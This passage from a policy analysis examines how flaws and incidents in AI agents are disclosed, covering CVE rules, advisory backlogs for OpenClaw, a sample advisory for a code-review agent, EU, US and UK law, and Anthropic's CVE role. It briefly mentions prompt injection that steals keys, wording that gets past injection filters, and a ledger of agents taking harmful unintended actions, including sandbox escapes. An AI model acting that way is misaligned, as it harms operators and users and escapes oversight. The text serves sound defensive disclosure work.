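However, a vendor can ignore a "should" in the CVE rules without breaking them. An authority must not assign a CVE number to a flaw that it does not intend to publish, unless somebody else has published it or is likely to. A vendor that fixes its own agent in secret therefore has to leave the flaw without a CVE. The CVE Program does not require its members to have any particular disclosure policy. A vendor that does assign a number must link to a public page about the flaw, so every CVE comes with at least a short notice.

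The rules also address several of the reasons that vendors give for treating a problem as part of the design:

- Authorities should count an insecure default setting as a vulnerability if it is surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable. They may exclude defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known.
- They should not count a way around a defence that is inherently imperfect, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its maker built it wrongly.
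- They should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, and when they still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, they should assign one.

New wording that gets past an injection filter would usually not deserve a CVE, because such filters are inherently imperfect. The gap in Copilot's protection for keys has a stronger case for one, because GitHub seems to have built that protection wrongly. Anthropic's review agent is harder to judge. Its documentation warns against untrusted pull requests, but one sentence on a web page is weak evidence that the risk is widely known.

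How CVEs are assigned for a weakness in a shared specification depends on whether developers can use the specification safely. If they can, each vulnerable product gets its own CVE. Otherwise, one CVE covers the specification. OX Security proposed safer ways to handle MCP's settings, which implies that a safe way exists, so the rules support assigning CVEs to the products rather than the protocol.

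Under CVE rules, products that contain the same faulty code share one CVE, so Anthropic was allowed to assign one only for its sandbox library. The same rules recommend that an advisory for the product cite the library's CVE, but Claude Code had no such advisory.

When vendors make the same mistake in separate code, each flaw should get its own CVE. A security team that reads about a flaw in Google's agent may therefore learn nothing about the matching flaw in Anthropic's. The authorities that assign CVEs should explain how they are related when that would make things clearer, so a coordinator who recognised a shared flaw pattern could link the records.

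After a flaw becomes public, the vendor has 72 hours to assign it a number. If the vendor refuses or doesn't answer, a researcher can take the case to a supervising organisation called a Root. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another authority assign the number within another 72 hours. It is unconfirmed whether anyone tried this for Guan's findings.

The August revision protects researchers who worry about bounty terms. An authority must offer at least one way to request a CVE without conditions that would obstruct the request, such as a ban on publishing. If it doesn't, it loses its right to decide first.

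### How many agent flaws have a CVE?

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), part of a non-profit that publishes security guidance, reviewed eight major AI security incidents between 1 January and 11 April. Reportedly, only one had a CVE.

This is weak evidence that vendors are withholding numbers. OWASP chose the cases for their importance and did not intend the list to be exhaustive, and some cases did not involve a flaw in an AI product. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes one such case, in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of data. A CVE for Claude would make no sense there, whatever flaws the agencies' own systems had. A better measure would be the share of confirmed flaws in agents that have a CVE, but nobody seems to have published that figure.

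OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, has the opposite problem. Within weeks of its launch it had more stars than any other project on GitHub, and researchers took an immediate interest. Ristig and Hill (2026), in *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks*, written for IBM, report that the project's maintainers had published more than 255 advisories by April 2026. CVE assignment could not keep up, they report, so many of the flaws were effectively invisible to organisations whose tools look only for CVEs.

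Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026), a bulletin from 8 April, gives an idea of the backlog. It covers 22 flaws and lists "N/A" instead of a CVE for some of them, including one that let people in a Discord voice channel bypass an access list.

Some people could still learn of flaws that had no CVE. The BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, relayed OpenClaw's advisories of 7 April in a machine-readable notice, *WID-SEC-W-2026-1005* (2026). Outsiders also supplied some of the missing CVE numbers. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026) reproduces a record that the security company VulnCheck provided in late April, with a link to the project's advisory.

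The 255 advisories show that many people examined OpenClaw and that its maintainers published what they found. They don't show that OpenClaw is more dangerous than a commercial agent with five advisories, because a vendor can keep its list short by fixing flaws silently. The total also mixes serious flaws with minor ones.

Few users can read a list of 255 notices, and most need to know only which version is safe and whether to replace their keys. One notice per release, with the serious flaws at the top, would probably reach more of them.

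A CVE may not be enough either. The American standards agency NIST runs a database that adds severity scores and standard product names to CVE records, and many scanners rely on those additions. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026), NIST announced in April that it would add them only for flaws known to be exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. Many agents could fall outside these groups, and their vendors would have to put complete version details in the CVE record themselves.

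### What an agent advisory should contain

An ordinary advisory identifies the affected versions, the danger and the remedy. An agent's users also need to know which model the vendor or researcher tested, which permissions make the attack possible, and what an attacker could still do after the fix. The example below is for an invented code-review agent.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The CVE, plus the vendor's own advisory number |
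| Affected versions or dates | Installed versions 2.0 to 2.3; hosted service from 1 December to 3 March |
| Model version | Tested with the model build of 12 January; customers can still select two older builds, which the vendor has not tested |
| Tool permissions | Affects agents that can run shell commands and post comments |
| Who could attack | Anyone able to open a pull request that starts the agent |
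| Possible harm | Theft of any key available to the job |
| Reliability | The harness exposed the keys every time; the injection worked in 6 of 20 attempts |
| Known attacks | None in the vendor's logs, which cover the last 30 days |
| Fix | Version 2.4 removes the keys from every process the agent can read |
| What to do | Upgrade, replace the keys, and check comments and job logs since 1 December |
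| Remaining risk | Outsiders can still influence the agent's reviews; remove shell access if the agent doesn't need it |
| Timeline and credit | Dates of the report, fix and notice; names of the finders |

The permissions may matter more than the version number. If two customers run the same version, but one's agent only reads code while the other's runs commands and holds a publishing key, only the second customer is in serious danger. With this field, customers can find out in a minute which situation they are in.

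The model version matters because a vendor can replace the model without changing the harness. An injection that fails on the new model may still work against customers using an older one. If the fault is entirely in the harness, the vendor can keep the model version field short.

Vendors will probably like the remaining-risk field least, because it requires them to admit that the repair is partial, and what they write could suggest the next attack. They can make that less likely by naming the permission users should remove, without describing the attack technique. Without the field, customers may take "fixed" to mean that strangers can no longer manipulate the agent.

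The entry on known attacks should also state the period that the vendor's logs cover. "No evidence of exploitation" means little if the logs cover only the last month of the time the flaw existed. Google's April advisory for Gemini CLI, which credited Novee and Pillar, already included the affected versions and instructions for users who had pinned a version. A vendor that writes notices like that would need to add only a few lines for an agent.

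### Incidents need their own notices

Disclosures of actual incidents leave out much of the same information. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a ledger kept by Manifold Security, the company that reported the flaw in Claude for Chrome. It lists 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action its operator did not intend. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

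An incident is a harmful event, whereas a vulnerability is a weakness that may never hurt anyone. An incident can also happen without a vulnerability in the usual sense. Ristig and Hill recount that in early 2026, attackers uploaded more than 1,100 malicious add-ons to the site where OpenClaw's users share them. Some of the add-ons installed software that steals information. The people who installed them urgently needed a warning, but they would not have received one through a CVE, because the CVE rules forbid treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

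Vulnerabilities and incidents also call for different timing. An embargo can protect users from a vulnerability, but after an incident the harm has already begun, and the people affected can't limit it until they know about it. Some of Manifold's cases were escapes from sandboxes, where the company may have had a flaw to fix before it could safely publish the details, but it could still have told the people affected.

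So 70 days is not an improvement on a 90-day embargo. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that it "might as well be two years". That is fair from a victim's point of view, but Manifold counts from the agent's first harmful action, which a company may not have noticed for weeks. The median also leaves out incidents that companies never disclosed.

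Manifold found that 92% of "core details" about the agents' setup, including system prompts and reasoning settings, were incomplete. Users can protect themselves without seeing an agent's system prompt, so this figure is less worrying than it looks. The missing root causes matter more, because without them other companies can't check whether their own agents would fail in the same way.

### Legal duties in the EU, US and UK

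The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products and any severe incident that affects a product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission.

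The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It submits all three through a single platform to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them how to reduce the risk. If it is slow to inform them, the response team can.

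An unexploited agent flaw does not trigger the duty. The Act's preamble excludes vulnerabilities that people find through good-faith research, so a demonstration like Guan's would not count unless the vendor also had reliable evidence of a real theft. The vendor could still report it voluntarily. Because the duty depends on evidence, a vendor that keeps poor logs will seldom have to report.

The Act becomes much more relevant to silent fixes on 11 December 2027. For products placed on the market from that date, manufacturers must publish information about each vulnerability once a security update is available, even if nobody has exploited it. The information must cover the affected product, the impact, the severity and the remedy. In justified cases, manufacturers can delay publication, but only until users have had a chance to install the update.

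The Act covers hosted agents less clearly. It applies to remote processing that a manufacturer designed for its product and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. That probably includes the servers behind a desktop agent, but an agent that customers reach only through a website may well not be covered. The Act also largely exempts free software that nobody makes money from, which could matter for projects like OpenClaw.

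American rules offer less. California's SB 53 requires high-revenue AI developers to report on their standards and on incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. The law mainly targets catastrophic risks, so developers would probably not have to report an agent that leaked one customer's keys. At the federal level, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, replaces fixed patching deadlines for flaws in the KEV catalogue with a risk score. The directive affects how quickly government agencies respond to warnings but doesn't require vendors to issue them.

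The UK government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The OWASP GenAI Security Project notes that the code has 13 principles and is voluntary. It is unconfirmed whether any UK law would require a vendor to announce an agent flaw.

### Anthropic's changes since July

Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). It can now assign CVE IDs to flaws in the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Anthropic therefore gets to decide first whether a flaw in one of its own agents, including hosted ones, receives an ID. It must also follow the CVE Program's rules, and the programme's board can remove an authority for serious or repeated failures to do so.

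Anthropic has also reportedly hired Lindsey Cerkovnik to head vulnerability disclosure. She ran the CISA branch that coordinates disclosures for the CVE Program. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that she would start a new job in November. In April, she had argued that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether her new job covers flaws in Anthropic's own agents or mainly those that Claude finds in other people's software.

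The policy changes since then apply to other people's software. When Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines on 16 November, it said disclosure norms were based on the assumptions that fixes happen at human speed and that independent rediscovery is unlikely. It added that "neither assumption holds today", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). From January it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. The same reasoning applies to reports about Anthropic's own agents, because other people can rediscover a flaw in Claude Code as easily as one in someone else's program.

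Anthropic's public dashboard shows that by 2 November the company had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. To keep the public informed about its own agents, Anthropic could publish the same kind of record for reports about them, giving the date of each report, the outcome and the first safe version.
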